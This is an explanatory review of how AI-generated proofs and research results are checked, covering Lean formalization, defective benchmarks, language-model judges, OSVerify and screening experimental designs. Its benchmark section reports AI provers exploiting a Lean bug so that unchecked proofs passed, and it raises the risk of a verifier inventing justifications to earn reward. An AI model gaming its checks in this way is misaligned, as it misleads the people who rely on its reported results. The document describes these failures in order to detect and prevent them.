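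But suppose the question was whether every prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. The answer is no, because 2 and 3 don't. Every step of the formal proof is right, but a reader who trusted the name "IsPrime" would get the wrong answer. In a large library, the definition of "IsPrime" could be thousands of lines from the theorem.

A statement that leaves something for the solver to fill in is also easy to game. Reservoir gives the example of a challenge to supply a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The challenge's author expects "true" or "false", but a solver could enter the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Reservoir recommends a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge leaves a definition open.

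### The audit of OpenAI's ten results

OpenAI published the ten results on August 1, 2026. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much of the release people would still have to read. The files stating the theorems, which people would still have to read, came to 55.6 KB, about a quarter of one percent of the total, while the proofs came to 20.6 MB. Kallel and El Louadi praise OpenAI for putting the statements in separate files to make them easier to check.

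The short files are harder to read than their size suggests. Although every file imports mathlib, the 38 theorem statements rely on 218 definitions written for the release, and an expert has to compare each one with the standard definition. The statement about the closest vector problem, which underlies some modern cryptography, uses 40 of these definitions, including its own version of Turing machines. Two other results use only three each. The repository lists the review status as "agent-reviewed", so there is no record that a human expert checked the statements, though one may have.

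One of the ten was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is that certain infinite groups can be recovered from operator algebras built from them. A critique appeared within a day. Its objection was that OpenAI's groups lacked a property the conjecture requires, that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and others pointed out an apparent error in the critique, which itself seemed to be machine-generated. The dispute was still unresolved after four weeks. Kallel and El Louadi, who work in management and take no side on the mathematics, found no public sign that a qualified specialist had read the 223-line statement and explained what it meant.

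Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, independently disproved the conjecture with a different pair of groups, and also describes OpenAI's groups as having the disputed property. This supports OpenAI's result, but Zhou did not audit the Lean statement.

Kallel and El Louadi list six ways a formal statement can differ from the question. Two of their examples come from Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres.

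| Mismatch | What an auditor should check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifier order | Whether a constant may vary when it should be fixed | Flyspeck's density bound allowed a different constant for each packing; the intended claim needs one for all |
| Substituted target | Whether the proved statement implies the intended one | Flyspeck proved a bound for finite containers and recovered the usual limit informally |
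| Custom definitions | Whether each one agrees with the standard meaning | The 218 definitions in OpenAI's release |
| Narrower domain | Whether the statement covers every intended case | The Connes statement considers only Hilbert spaces at the same size level in Lean as the group |
| Doubtful construction | Whether the object that meets the formal condition is the intended one | The dispute over the Connes groups |
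| Custom model of computation | Whether machines and complexity classes are the usual ones | The closest vector statement |

"Doubtful construction" doesn't seem to fit the Connes dispute. Kallel and El Louadi found that the Lean statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way. If the statement is that groups with all the required properties exist, as it normally would be for a counterexample, then the kernel has already checked that the groups in the proof have them. The kernel would have rejected the proof if it used a lemma that didn't apply to those groups. Any error would then have to come from the other definitions or a kernel bug.

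### Defects in formal benchmarks

Formal statements can be wrong even in widely used benchmarks. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checkers on five Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample or assumptions that nothing can satisfy. These counts don't give error rates, because the same problem can appear in several variants and many warnings are harmless.

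Many of the warnings concern Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Lean gives every operation a value, so 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers and 2 / 0 is also 0. A theorem that doesn't exclude such cases may be false, or true for a trivial reason. Other statements lack an assumption or omit half of the question. Harmonic's prover Aristotle once solved an Erdős problem in a weaker form than Erdős had intended, and people noticed the mistake only because the proof was trivial.

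These defects can make a prover look better or worse than it is. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements. Of two provers that had solved none of the originals, one then solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered pass rates.

Provers also exploited the checking software. A bug in older versions of Lean let the "apply?" tactic report success without producing a theorem that had passed the normal kernel check. At least three proofs attributed to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to find any loophole that increases their reward, so a filter should use the strictest checks during training as well as at the end.

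### Checking the statement

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no tool can certify that a formal statement matches an informal question, because a tool could only compare the statement with another formal version of the question, which a person would also have to judge. The argument is sound, but a filter needs only low error rates, and software can do some of the checking. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes LeanTrail, a system that compares a paper's claims with a Lean project and determines how much of each claim the project covers. It was right for about 92 percent of 98 items. On a set of 92 problems chosen largely for their known faults, GPT-5.2 found 91 percent of the faults, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that only 24 percent of its warnings were correct. At those rates, a model's warnings can help an expert decide where to look but shouldn't be enough to reject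 a statement.

To audit a formalization, *AIProver* (2026) instructs a model to match each clause of the original English to the part of the formal statement that expresses it, including every object, assumption and quantifier as well as the conclusion. The model then looks for anything in the formal statement that the English doesn't require. Eigner and colleagues add a perturbation test, which reruns the check after changing one assumption or constant. If the proof still works without an assumption that should matter, something is probably wrong.

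Some cases will still require judgment. In *Fyan* (2026), an automatic audit gave 51 statements an intermediate grade because they differed from the original text in ways that needed an argument or changed the claim in one direction. Experts considered 18 consistent with the original and 33 inconsistent. A project should decide beforehand whether to accept a statement that is stronger than the original or merely equivalent to it.

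The purpose of the check also matters. Eigner and colleagues cite a Lean formalization of a Navier–Stokes proof in which one estimate used five additional derivatives where the paper used four. The formalization therefore did not check the paper's own argument. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, as long as the final theorem is the right one.

### What a formal proof costs

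The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about it. The proof took 18 pages, but a complete Lean version took 1.2 million lines, as Epoch AI notes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The paper could cite a deep theorem of number theory in a sentence, but the Lean version had to prove it from scratch because Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, did not contain it.

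Kevin Buzzard, in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, writes that formalizing the number theory behind this project still seemed like a fantasy in 2025. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI then guided the company's Sol model through the whole formalization in three weeks. By comparison, Mathlib, which has 2.3 million lines, took nine years. Machines have made long formal proofs practical, and nobody has to read most of the lines because the kernel checks them.

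People still have to read the definitions, and AI systems often write those badly. The expert reviewer in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) found that definitions were the weakest part of a formalization written largely by an AI agent. Dozens of them were too specific and often unnecessary, the reviewer found. Using mathlib's definitions wherever possible would save much of this reading.

Formalization also uses computing budget that could have gone into solving the problem. Epoch AI gave five models $300 for each of 68 unsolved Erdős problems and counted only proofs that passed Comparator. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other models solved none. In some failed attempts, the model may have found the right idea but run out of money before it could formalize it. The scores don't show whether this happened. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra brought its total to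 five. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but all attempts together cost more than $220,000.

### When to require one

A formal proof is most useful when experts can check its statement much faster than they could check the argument. In July 2026 a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-generated counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Grothendieck's. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean version, and he received a 1,076-line file four hours later. After scanning the file for dangerous commands, he needed less than five minutes to confirm that the statement used only mathlib's concepts and correctly expressed the claim, and that the proof compiled. In cases like this, a filter can reasonably require a formal proof from everyone, especially if others will build on the result.

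Requiring Lean formalizations as a general rule, though, would lose too many valid candidates. According to Eigner and colleagues, about 42 percent of the top-line results in OpenAI's October release have them. A filter that required them would have discarded the other 58 percent, whether or not they were correct.

Partial proofs are a good compromise when the missing part is a known theorem. Less than a week after the unit distance result, the company Logical Intelligence had proved in Lean that the deep theorem implied the counterexample. Reviewers then only had to confirm that the theorem was established and that the formal version stated it correctly. Axiom Math's *verify proof* tool lets users name lemmas that may remain unproved. Lean can also check individual steps of a written proof, but *FaithSieve* (2026) treats a successful check as strong evidence only if the formal step faithfully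 expresses the written one.

However, accepted lemmas may be worth very little if they don't help prove the main result. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes a submission with 21 auxiliary theorems that the kernel had accepted. None of them was a step toward the main result, which remained unproved. The audit rules in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) distinguish a faithful statement with a gap in its proof from a statement with extra assumptions. A filter could pass the first to reviewers with the gap marked, but should return the second for correction, even if its proof is complete.

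A project can skip formalization when an expert could read the proof in an hour, or when mathlib lacks the field's basic concepts and the statement would need dozens of new definitions. In the second case, a specialist could take longer to audit the statement than to read the proof.

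## Using language models to check written arguments

Most AI-written proofs are in ordinary prose, without a Lean version. To check them, a filter needs a language-model judge, which is a language model asked to decide whether a proof is correct. Its verdict is not guaranteed to be right, because the judge can miss a fatal error or flag a sound step as wrong.

Overlooked errors are the bigger weakness. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had weak and strong models judge proofs, most of them for competition problems. The weak models accepted about the same share of correct proofs as the strong ones but rejected far fewer of the flawed ones. Asking the same model repeatedly or narrowing each question can help it find more errors, but both methods can also make the filter reject more valid candidates.

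### One judgment of the whole candidate

The simplest judge reads the problem and the candidate answer once, then answers yes or no. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *UQ* while building a filter for answers to unsolved questions. Because the test required known answers, they used 500 model-written answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard exam. Only 65 of the 500 (13 percent) were right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given a one-line prompt, passed about 445 answers, including 59 of the right ones. Its precision was 13.3 percent, so reviewers would have gained almost nothing from the filter. OpenAI's o3 did better with the same prompt, passing about 246 answers, of which 51 were right.

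Newer models are better judges, but a model that solves problems well may still judge badly. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but it graded olympiad proofs with only 50 percent accuracy in a test cited by Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. In the exam test, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3 but was less accurate at judging answers. A project should therefore choose a judge by testing models on labelled candidates, not by their scores as solvers.

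A single yes-or-no verdict also gives the project no threshold to adjust. If the judge rejects too many valid candidates, the only remedy is to reword the prompt or change the model.

### Voting rules

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same judge may pass a proof once and reject it the next time. A filter can use this variation by collecting several independent judgments and scoring the candidate by the share that reject it. Three common rules are majority voting, which rejects a candidate if more than half of the judgments do; the pessimistic rule, which rejects it if even one does; and the optimistic rule, which rejects it only if all do.

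In a hypothetical case, suppose a model rejects a flawed proof 30 percent of the time and a sound one 5 percent of the time, and that its judgments are independent. A majority vote of eight judgments would reject only 6 percent of flawed proofs, compared with 30 percent for a single judgment, because most judgments miss the error. The pessimistic rule, which rejects a proof if any of the eight judgments is negative, would reject 94 percent of flawed proofs but also 34 percent of sound ones.

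In practice, Huang and colleagues found that adding votes barely changed results under majority voting, but under pessimistic voting it steadily improved a score that gives equal weight to the shares of valid and invalid proofs judged correctly. A project that must not lose valid candidates should not use that score, because a filter can reject more valid proofs and still score higher if it also rejects enough additional invalid ones.

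In the exam test, o3 judged each answer five times. With majority voting, the filter passed about 143 answers, of which 37 were right. When one objection was enough to reject an answer, it passed about 34, of which 9 were right. The stricter rule lost 28 right answers and barely improved precision: reviewers would have read just under four answers for each right one under either rule.

A better approach is to use labelled candidates to choose how many objections should lead to rejection. Even with the best threshold, though, adding votes eventually stops helping. When Nie and colleagues raised the number of votes from 16 to 64, while allowing 5 percent of valid solutions to be rejected, the share of invalid solutions rejected fell from 41.4 to 39.7 percent on problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. On First Proof problems it stayed at 35.6 percent. More votes only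 give a better estimate of how often the judge would reject each candidate. If it would reject a valid proof 60 percent of the time and a flawed one 20 percent of the time, adding votes will not correct their ranking.

### Checking a proof in pieces

A language model that judges a whole proof several times can miss the same subtle step every time. Huang and colleagues therefore have the model focus on smaller and smaller parts. If it finds no error in the whole proof, the program splits the text in half and asks about each half, then about each quarter. The process stops when the model reports an error, so a proof with an obvious mistake takes only one check. A proof that looks sound gets up to seven checks over three rounds.

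In a test with GPT-5-mini on 300 olympiad proofs, this method rejected about 84 percent of the flawed proofs, compared with about 68 percent for a single judgment. It also rejected 14.3 percent of the correct proofs, up from 7.7 percent.

Some of those false rejections came from mistakes in the labels. Huang and colleagues reread 20 proofs that human graders had marked correct and GPT-5-mini had rejected. In ten, the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed. In six, its objection was real but minor, and in four it was nonsense. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. A project that measures a strong judge against human labels should therefore have experts recheck every apparent false rejection. Otherwise it may loosen its threshold to pass proofs that are wrong.

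Splitting a text by length can separate a step from the assumptions it needs. Barkallah and colleagues avoid this by first rewriting the proof, which they call pseudo-formalization. The rewritten proof is still in ordinary language, but consists of modules, each with its premises, a conclusion and an argument from one to the other. The format also records which modules use the conclusions of others, and forbids circles. Checking has four steps:

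1. A language model rewrites the proof as modules. It can then compare the result with the original and correct any differences.
2. The model checks each module separately. It assumes that any earlier result the module uses is true, but checks that the result's premises hold there.
3. A further call, the calibrator, turns the list of objections into a verdict, following a written description of how strict to be.
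4. The program repeats the process several times and rejects the proof if any run does.

In one olympiad solution, an early result stated that a set S could not contain both a number d and its negative. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all nonzero members of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. In a long proof, a reader could easily miss this error. The rewritten version placed the earlier result next to the argument that misused it, and the checker flagged the lemma.

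Barkallah and colleagues mostly measured how well the method finds individual errors, rather than how well it separates correct proofs from incorrect ones. They ran it eight times per solution with GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems in which experts have labelled every step. The method found about 90 percent of the wrong steps, as did a judge reading the original text eight times, but it raised 28 percent fewer false alarms. On 16 First Proof solutions, a single run with the stronger GPT-5.5 found 66 percent of the errors that referees had reported, compared with 54 percent for the ordinary judge. About 77 percent of the method's objections matched a referee's. Only three of the 16 solutions were correct, too few to give a useful false-rejection rate.

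Much of the benefit seems to come from the rewriting. A model that judged the whole rewritten proof at once, rather than module by module, still did better than one that judged the original. Judging each step of the original separately did worse than the full method, whether or not the judge could see the rest of the solution. But the rewriting may repair a flawed step without anyone noticing, or damage a sound one, in which case the model checks a different proof from the one the generator produced.

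As in Lean, a proof can prove the wrong theorem even if every step is sound, so a filter also has to check the proof as a whole. For the First Proof solutions, Barkallah and colleagues added a separate check that the theorem proved was the one requested. Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno (2026) do something similar for theoretical physics in *Solver Agent*. Their system records assumptions, derivations and code. Separate agents check individual steps and rerun calculations, and the system releases an answer only after a review of the complete solution.

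### Training a verifier

Instead of only changing the prompts, a developer can train the judge. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely. They generated proofs for problems from a collection of about 17,500, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. A complete proof received 1, a proof with minor gaps 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. The verifier had to list the problems it found and give a score. If the expert's score was s and the verifier's was s′, its reward was

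1 − |s′ − s|

so it earned 1 for agreeing exactly and 0 for calling a worthless proof perfect.

A verifier can earn this reward in full even if it invents its reason for giving a flawed proof the right score. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the problems the verifier listed were real and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied those ratings, so they are weaker evidence than a fresh review by mathematicians would be.

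The meta-verifier also allowed new proofs to be labelled automatically. The system analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem. If it confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets a 1. Otherwise, an expert labels the proof or it is left out of the training data. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

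At its most demanding, the system keeps refining its proofs until one passes all 64 checks or it has completed 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to expert graders. Requiring 64 passes suits a generator, which can try again after a valid proof is rejected, much better than it suits a filter. If each check wrongly rejected a valid proof 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, 47 percent of valid proofs would fail at least one of the 64.

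### Filtering answers to unsolved questions

UQ is a collection of 500 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, that nobody had answered for at least two years. Many are mathematical, but others are about programming, history or science fiction, so the filter can't rely on the structure of a proof. Nie, Liu and colleagues combined simple judgments into what they call compound validators. Their standard version has three stages:

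1. The model works out what question the answer would fit and compares it with the real one. An answer that has drifted off the subject fails here.
2. The model looks for errors of fact, arithmetic and logic.
3. The model decides whether the answer is correct and complete.

Each stage has three rounds of judgment, and the pipeline discards an answer after a single rejection in any round. On the exam questions, the pipeline with o3 as the judge reached a precision of 31 percent, up from 21 percent for a single judgment by o3. It also largely removed the judges' tendency to overrate answers from their own model family. But it kept only 34 percent of the right answers. The most precise version required answers to pass with both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It passed 40 of the 500 answers, of which 16 were right, and discarded the other 49 right answers. Its accuracy was 85.4 percent, lower than the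 87 percent a filter would get by rejecting everything.

Adding rounds did not reliably help. With five rounds per stage instead of three, the o3 pipeline kept a smaller share of the right answers, 25 percent, and its precision fell to 26 percent. Every stage ends in a yes or no, so the project couldn't recover the lost answers by moving a threshold.

The best model's answers passed the filter on only 15 percent of the unsolved questions. Across all models, 144 questions had an answer that passed. Reviewers were able to check the answers to 91 of these and confirmed 10, or about one in nine. Many of the answers that failed review cited references that don't exist. A program that looks up every citation could have rejected those before any expert saw them.

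Nie, Liu and colleagues deliberately favoured precision over keeping right answers because, they argue, hard questions attract plausible wrong answers that take costly expert time to check. That may be reasonable for a benchmark, where losing a right answer only lowers some model's score. If the exam results carried over, a research project using the same filter would lose about two-thirds of its discoveries.

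### How OSVerify works

In OSVerify, Nie and colleagues have the opposite priority and cap the share of valid solutions that are rejected. Their main idea is that checking whether a particular error is real is easier than finding one in a long solution, so they use separate model calls for the two tasks.

To split a solution, the model cuts it at a natural boundary into two consecutive parts, then cuts each part the same way. It stops when a part is too simple to divide or it reaches a depth limit. With the usual limit of two, a solution yields at most seven overlapping pieces: the whole, two parts, and four smaller parts.

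The model concentrates on one piece of the solution at a time, with the problem and the complete solution also provided, and lists specific errors. Each entry quotes the passage, states what is wrong with it and explains how the mistake affects the result. Looking at the whole solution helps the model find a missing case or a proof of the wrong claim, while looking at small pieces helps it find a bad inference. The program then merges identical entries.

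**Validating errors.** The program sends each proposed error to a fresh model call, again with the complete problem and solution. This validator first decides whether the error exists. If the objection relies on a counterexample, the prompt requires the validator to check that the example satisfies every assumption of the claim it is meant to refute. The validator then labels the error "not real", "minor" or "substantial", where "substantial" means serious enough to invalidate the solution. The program repeats this 16 times and uses the share of "substantial" labels to estimate the probability that the error is fatal.

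**Scoring.** The rejection score of a solution is the highest probability among its proposed errors:

score = max over proposed errors e of P(e is substantial)

A solution with no proposed errors scores zero. The filter rejects any solution whose score reaches the threshold.

Taking the maximum makes sense because one fatal error invalidates a proof. With an average, a generator could obscure a fatal error among trivial ones. But each additional proposal gives the validator another chance to misjudge a valid solution, so a broad search for errors needs an accurate validator.

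What counts as minor depends on the field and the purpose. For competition solutions, the instructions treat a missing nontrivial argument as substantial. For First Proof, they allow an expert's sketch to omit even a difficult derivation if the sketch gives a coherent route and nothing shows that the route fails. Each project has to write its own version of this rule, which in effect defines "valid" for that project.

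### A flawed proof, step by step

In one problem from Hard2Verify, someone divides a large rectangle into finitely many smaller ones, with sides parallel to its own, so that no three of them share a corner. An ant starts at the bottom-left corner of the large rectangle. On each move, it chooses a small rectangle that has a corner where it is standing and walks along one side of that rectangle to another corner. The task is to prove that if the ant reaches the top-right corner of the large rectangle, it has chosen some small rectangle at least twice.

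One AI-written solution begins with the claim that every cut must run all the way across the large rectangle, so that the pieces form parallel strips. The justification is that if a vertical cut stopped at an interior point P, the rectangle above or below would also have a corner at P, so three rectangles would share a corner. The rest of the solution counts the ant's moves from strip to strip. The benchmark's experts had marked this solution correct. Nie and colleagues found the error while auditing the labels, not in a run of OSVerify, so the proposals and votes below are invented to show how the algorithm would handle it.

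The model first splits the solution into the claim about strips and the counting argument. Suppose it then proposes three errors:

| Proposed error | What the validator should find | "Substantial" votes |
|---|---|---|
| The solution never mentions the case of a single, undivided rectangle | Real but minor: the ant needs at least two moves, and both use the same rectangle | 1 of 16 |
| A two-by-two grid of rectangles is not a set of strips, so the claim is false | Not real: four rectangles share the centre of the grid, which the problem forbids | 0 of 16 |
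| A vertical cut can end in the middle of another rectangle's side, so it need not cross the whole rectangle | Substantial | 15 of 16 |

Dividing a square with sides of length 2 into three rectangles confirms the third error. One rectangle fills the top half, and a vertical cut divides the bottom half into two smaller squares. Both small squares have a corner where the cut ends, at the centre of the large square. The top rectangle does not, because that point is in the middle of its bottom side. No three rectangles share a corner anywhere, so the example satisfies the problem's condition, but the pieces aren't parallel strips. The counting argument depends on the strips, so the proof fails.

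The rejection score is 15/16, or about 0.94, so a threshold of 0.8 would reject the solution. Averaging the three proposals would have given only 0.33. The second proposal shows why the validator has to check the assumptions. Its conclusion, that the claim about strips is false, happens to be right, but its counterexample is not allowed. The same kind of mistake could get a valid proof rejected.

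### Benchmark results

Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with simpler judges on Putnam100, Hard2Verify and FirstProof-Eval. The judges could not see reference solutions or use a proof checker. The researchers deliberately used weak models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5-mini, because the newest models might be able to solve many of these problems, whereas a research filter has to judge work that may be beyond its own ability. The table gives the percentage of invalid solutions that each method rejected with gpt-oss-120b while rejecting at most 5 percent of valid ones. A zero means the method could stay within that limit only by accepting every solution.

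| | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Invalid / valid solutions* | *58 / 50* | *163 / 37* | *59 / 35* |
| One judgment | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| 16 votes, pessimistic rule | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 16 votes, optimistic rule | 19.7 | 33.3 | 29.8 |
| 16 votes, best threshold | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

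Compared with the best voting threshold, OSVerify reduced the number of invalid solutions left for reviewers by 52 percent on Putnam100, 50 percent on Hard2Verify and 34 percent on FirstProof-Eval. With GPT-5-mini, the share of invalid solutions rejected rose from 58.1 to 82.9 percent on Putnam100 and from 42.6 to 60.0 percent on FirstProof-Eval, but only from 82.9 to 85.7 percent on Hard2Verify. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5-mini did equally well with the pessimistic rule and the best threshold, so a team with a good judge and fairly easy material may not need a more complex method.

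These percentages are less certain than they look. The 5 percent limit allowed a filter to reject two valid solutions on Putnam100 and one on each of the other sets, so a single proof could move the threshold a long way. When Nie and colleagues redrew the votes, OSVerify's result on Putnam100 had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. They also chose each threshold on the same solutions they used to measure it, which makes every method with a threshold look better than it is, although a further test on Putnam problems used separate valid solutions. Wrong labels can also distort the results. Before the experiment, Hard2Verify listed 42 solutions as valid, but the audit found that five were wrong. A filter that correctly rejected those five would have appeared to have a false-rejection rate of 12 percent.

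Another weakness of Putnam100 is that a judge could do well partly by preferring the style of the official solutions. The valid solutions are official ones from the competition's archive, while language models wrote all the invalid ones. In Hard2Verify, models wrote both the valid and the invalid solutions.

Nie and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b as a validator on 1,687 proposed errors, rewarding it for telling substantial errors from the rest. After training, the share of invalid solutions rejected rose by 19 percentage points on Putnam100, which resembles most of the training data, and by 4 points on FirstProof-Eval. It fell slightly on Hard2Verify. Training the validator can't help with errors that the proposer misses, and on Hard2Verify the untrained validator had already confirmed an error in nearly every invalid solution where the proposer had found one.

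Better proposals improve the results. On Hard2Verify, Nie and colleagues used pseudo-formal block checking to find errors and their own validator to confirm them. This combination rejected 94.4 percent of invalid solutions at the same limit, compared with 84.7 percent for OSVerify alone. A team that already has a step checker can therefore keep it and add a validator.

OSVerify uses many more tokens (words or parts of words) than a single judgment. On Hard2Verify, it used about 187,000 per solution, with 52,000 for splitting, 44,000 for proposing errors, and 92,000 for validating them. But voting catches fewer invalid solutions with the same number of tokens. At about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, the best voting setup rejected 41.4 percent of invalid solutions, the best OSVerify setup 86.2 percent, and the best one with the trained validator 94.8 percent. These figures are higher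 than those in the table because the best settings were picked after seeing the results. To save tokens, a project can limit the depth to two, which gives most of the benefit of splitting. It can also use fewer validation votes if it can tolerate 10 percent false rejections, though stricter limits require more votes.

### Finding errors in real papers

Research papers are longer than competition solutions, and their errors are harder to label. SPOT, an early benchmark released in 2025 by Son and colleagues, is based on published errata and retractions. Nie and colleagues cite it as evidence that models could find expert-confirmed errors, but with low precision. Barkallah and colleagues later collected 100 mathematics papers from arXiv whose authors had acknowledged a total of 109 errors. Even after eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini, block checking missed about 40 percent of these errors, and it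 reported several per paper that matched none of the 109.

Newer models find many more errors. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) tested eleven models on MathErrataBench, a set of 200 arXiv preprints, mainly in numerical analysis, with 717 known issues. Most of the issues are ones that authors corrected in later versions. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4 percent of them, including 45 of the 47 serious ones. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 54.1 percent, and the best model with downloadable weights, GLM-5.3, found 51.5 percent.

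A complete review is still difficult. GPT-6 Astra found every known issue in 46 percent of the papers, and described them all correctly, including their severity, in only 12 percent. On average, models found 35 percent of overclaims, where a paper's text claims more than its mathematics supports, compared with 50 percent of the issues in formal results. Many overclaims don't matter for a filter that only checks whether the main theorem is right, but such a filter still needs accurate estimates of severity.

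The benchmark doesn't penalise false alarms. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, while the other models reported between 2 and 7. It found fewer than three known issues per paper on average, so about 12 of the 15 matched no known issue. Some of those were probably real errors that the authors never corrected, but nobody has measured how many.

### How false alarms become false rejections

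An author looking for mistakes can tolerate a dozen doubtful reports, because dismissing a bad one may take only a minute. In a filter that rejects on any serious objection, one false report is enough to discard a valid paper. If a checker makes an average of λ false claims of a fatal error per valid candidate, and these occur independently, the share of valid candidates it rejects is

1 − e^(−λ)

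If the filter makes an average of one false claim of a fatal error per candidate, it rejects 63 percent of valid candidates. To reject only 5 percent, it can make at most about one such claim for every twenty valid candidates. If one in twelve of GPT-6 Astra's unmatched reports were a false claim of a fatal error, and it made such claims at the same rate on valid papers, it would reject most valid papers.

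Checkers are more likely to wrongly reject longer proofs. A checker that wrongly rejects one sound step in a hundred will reject about 10 percent of valid ten-step proofs and 63 percent of valid hundred-step proofs. A threshold chosen on short competition solutions may therefore be much too strict for research papers.

Real errors can cause false rejections too. A wrong constant that any expert could fix does not invalidate a theorem, so a filter that rejects the paper for it loses a valid candidate. For this reason, OSVerify's validator separates minor errors from substantial ones, and its threshold depends on how valid solutions score.

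A checker with high precision in finding errors can still reject many valid papers. Suppose it examines 90 flawed papers and 10 valid ones, finds three real errors in each flawed paper, and wrongly reports one fatal error in each valid one. Of its 280 reports, 270 are right, a precision of 96 percent, but it has rejected every valid paper. A checker that makes many false reports can also reject few valid papers, since a hundred false reports do less harm if they all fall on five valid papers than if they fall on fifty. A project should therefore run its checker on valid candidates of the usual length and count how many receive at least one objection serious enough to reject them.

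## Predicting which designs and hypotheses will survive an experiment

A filter can judge a proof from its text alone, but to judge a designed protein or a new way of training a language model, it has to predict the result of an experiment or a long computation.

Labels are also slower and more expensive to get. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used 35 research ideas that had taken experts an average of 103 hours each to implement. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,653 machine-learning experiments that used about 172,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, an average of about 65 hours per experiment.

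The relative importance of false positives and false negatives often changes too. Software can propose millions of crystals or proteins, so a laboratory can tolerate a filter that rejects most of the good ones, as long as those it tests tend to work. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (*Matbench Discovery*, 2023) think that trying to validate an unstable crystal usually costs much more than missing a stable one. By contrast, a filter for proofs of a famous conjecture needs to avoid rejecting a valid proof, because it may only ever receive one.

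### Enrichment

A laboratory can usually run only a fixed number of tests, so it wants to know how many more successes a filter will bring. The usual measure is enrichment, which is the hit rate after filtering divided by the hit rate before, where a hit is a candidate that passes the experiment. Enrichment therefore equals precision divided by the base rate.

Suppose software designs 10,000 proteins, 100 of them work, and the laboratory can test 100. Testing 100 at random would find one working design, or hit, on average. If 12 of a filter's 100 top-ranked designs work, the hit rate rises from 1 to 12 percent, a 12-fold enrichment, and the number of tests per hit falls from 100 to about 8. The laboratory never tests the other 88 working designs, and enrichment doesn't measure that loss.

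Even a perfect filter can't have an enrichment above 1 divided by the base rate. The limit is 100 in this example, but only 2 if half of all designs work. Enrichment figures from projects with different base rates are therefore hard to compare.

The hit rate before filtering is expensive to measure because it means testing designs that will mostly fail. If the laboratory tests 300 random designs and finds 3 hits, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 percent, and the filter's enrichment from 4 to 58. Testing two filters side by side on the same target avoids this problem, since the comparison needs only their relative hit rates.

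Many published performance figures come from retrospective tests, in which researchers apply a filter to candidates whose results they already have. They can then pick whichever cut-off works best, and an earlier filter may already have removed the obvious failures. In a prospective test, researchers fix the filter and use it to choose candidates before running the experiments. Prospective results are much better evidence of how the filter will do on the next batch.

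### Crystals near the stability boundary

For crystals, the slow check is usually density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical calculation of a material's energy. According to Riebesell and colleagues, DFT takes up as much as 45 percent of the computing time on one British supercomputer. Machine-learning models estimate the same energy far faster but less accurately, so researchers use them to choose which crystals to check with DFT.

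A crystal with a low energy can still be unstable, because its atoms might reach an even lower energy by separating into other materials. Suppose elements A and B form a known compound AB with an energy of −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom, relative to the pure elements. A new crystal with three A atoms for every B could split into AB and pure A, with half its atoms in each, for an average of −0.5 eV per atom. If the new crystal's energy is −0.45 eV per atom, it is 0.05 eV per atom above that mixture and will tend to decompose. The convex hull is the set of lowest energies that known materials or their mixtures can reach at each composition. A crystal counts as stable if its energy is on or below the hull.

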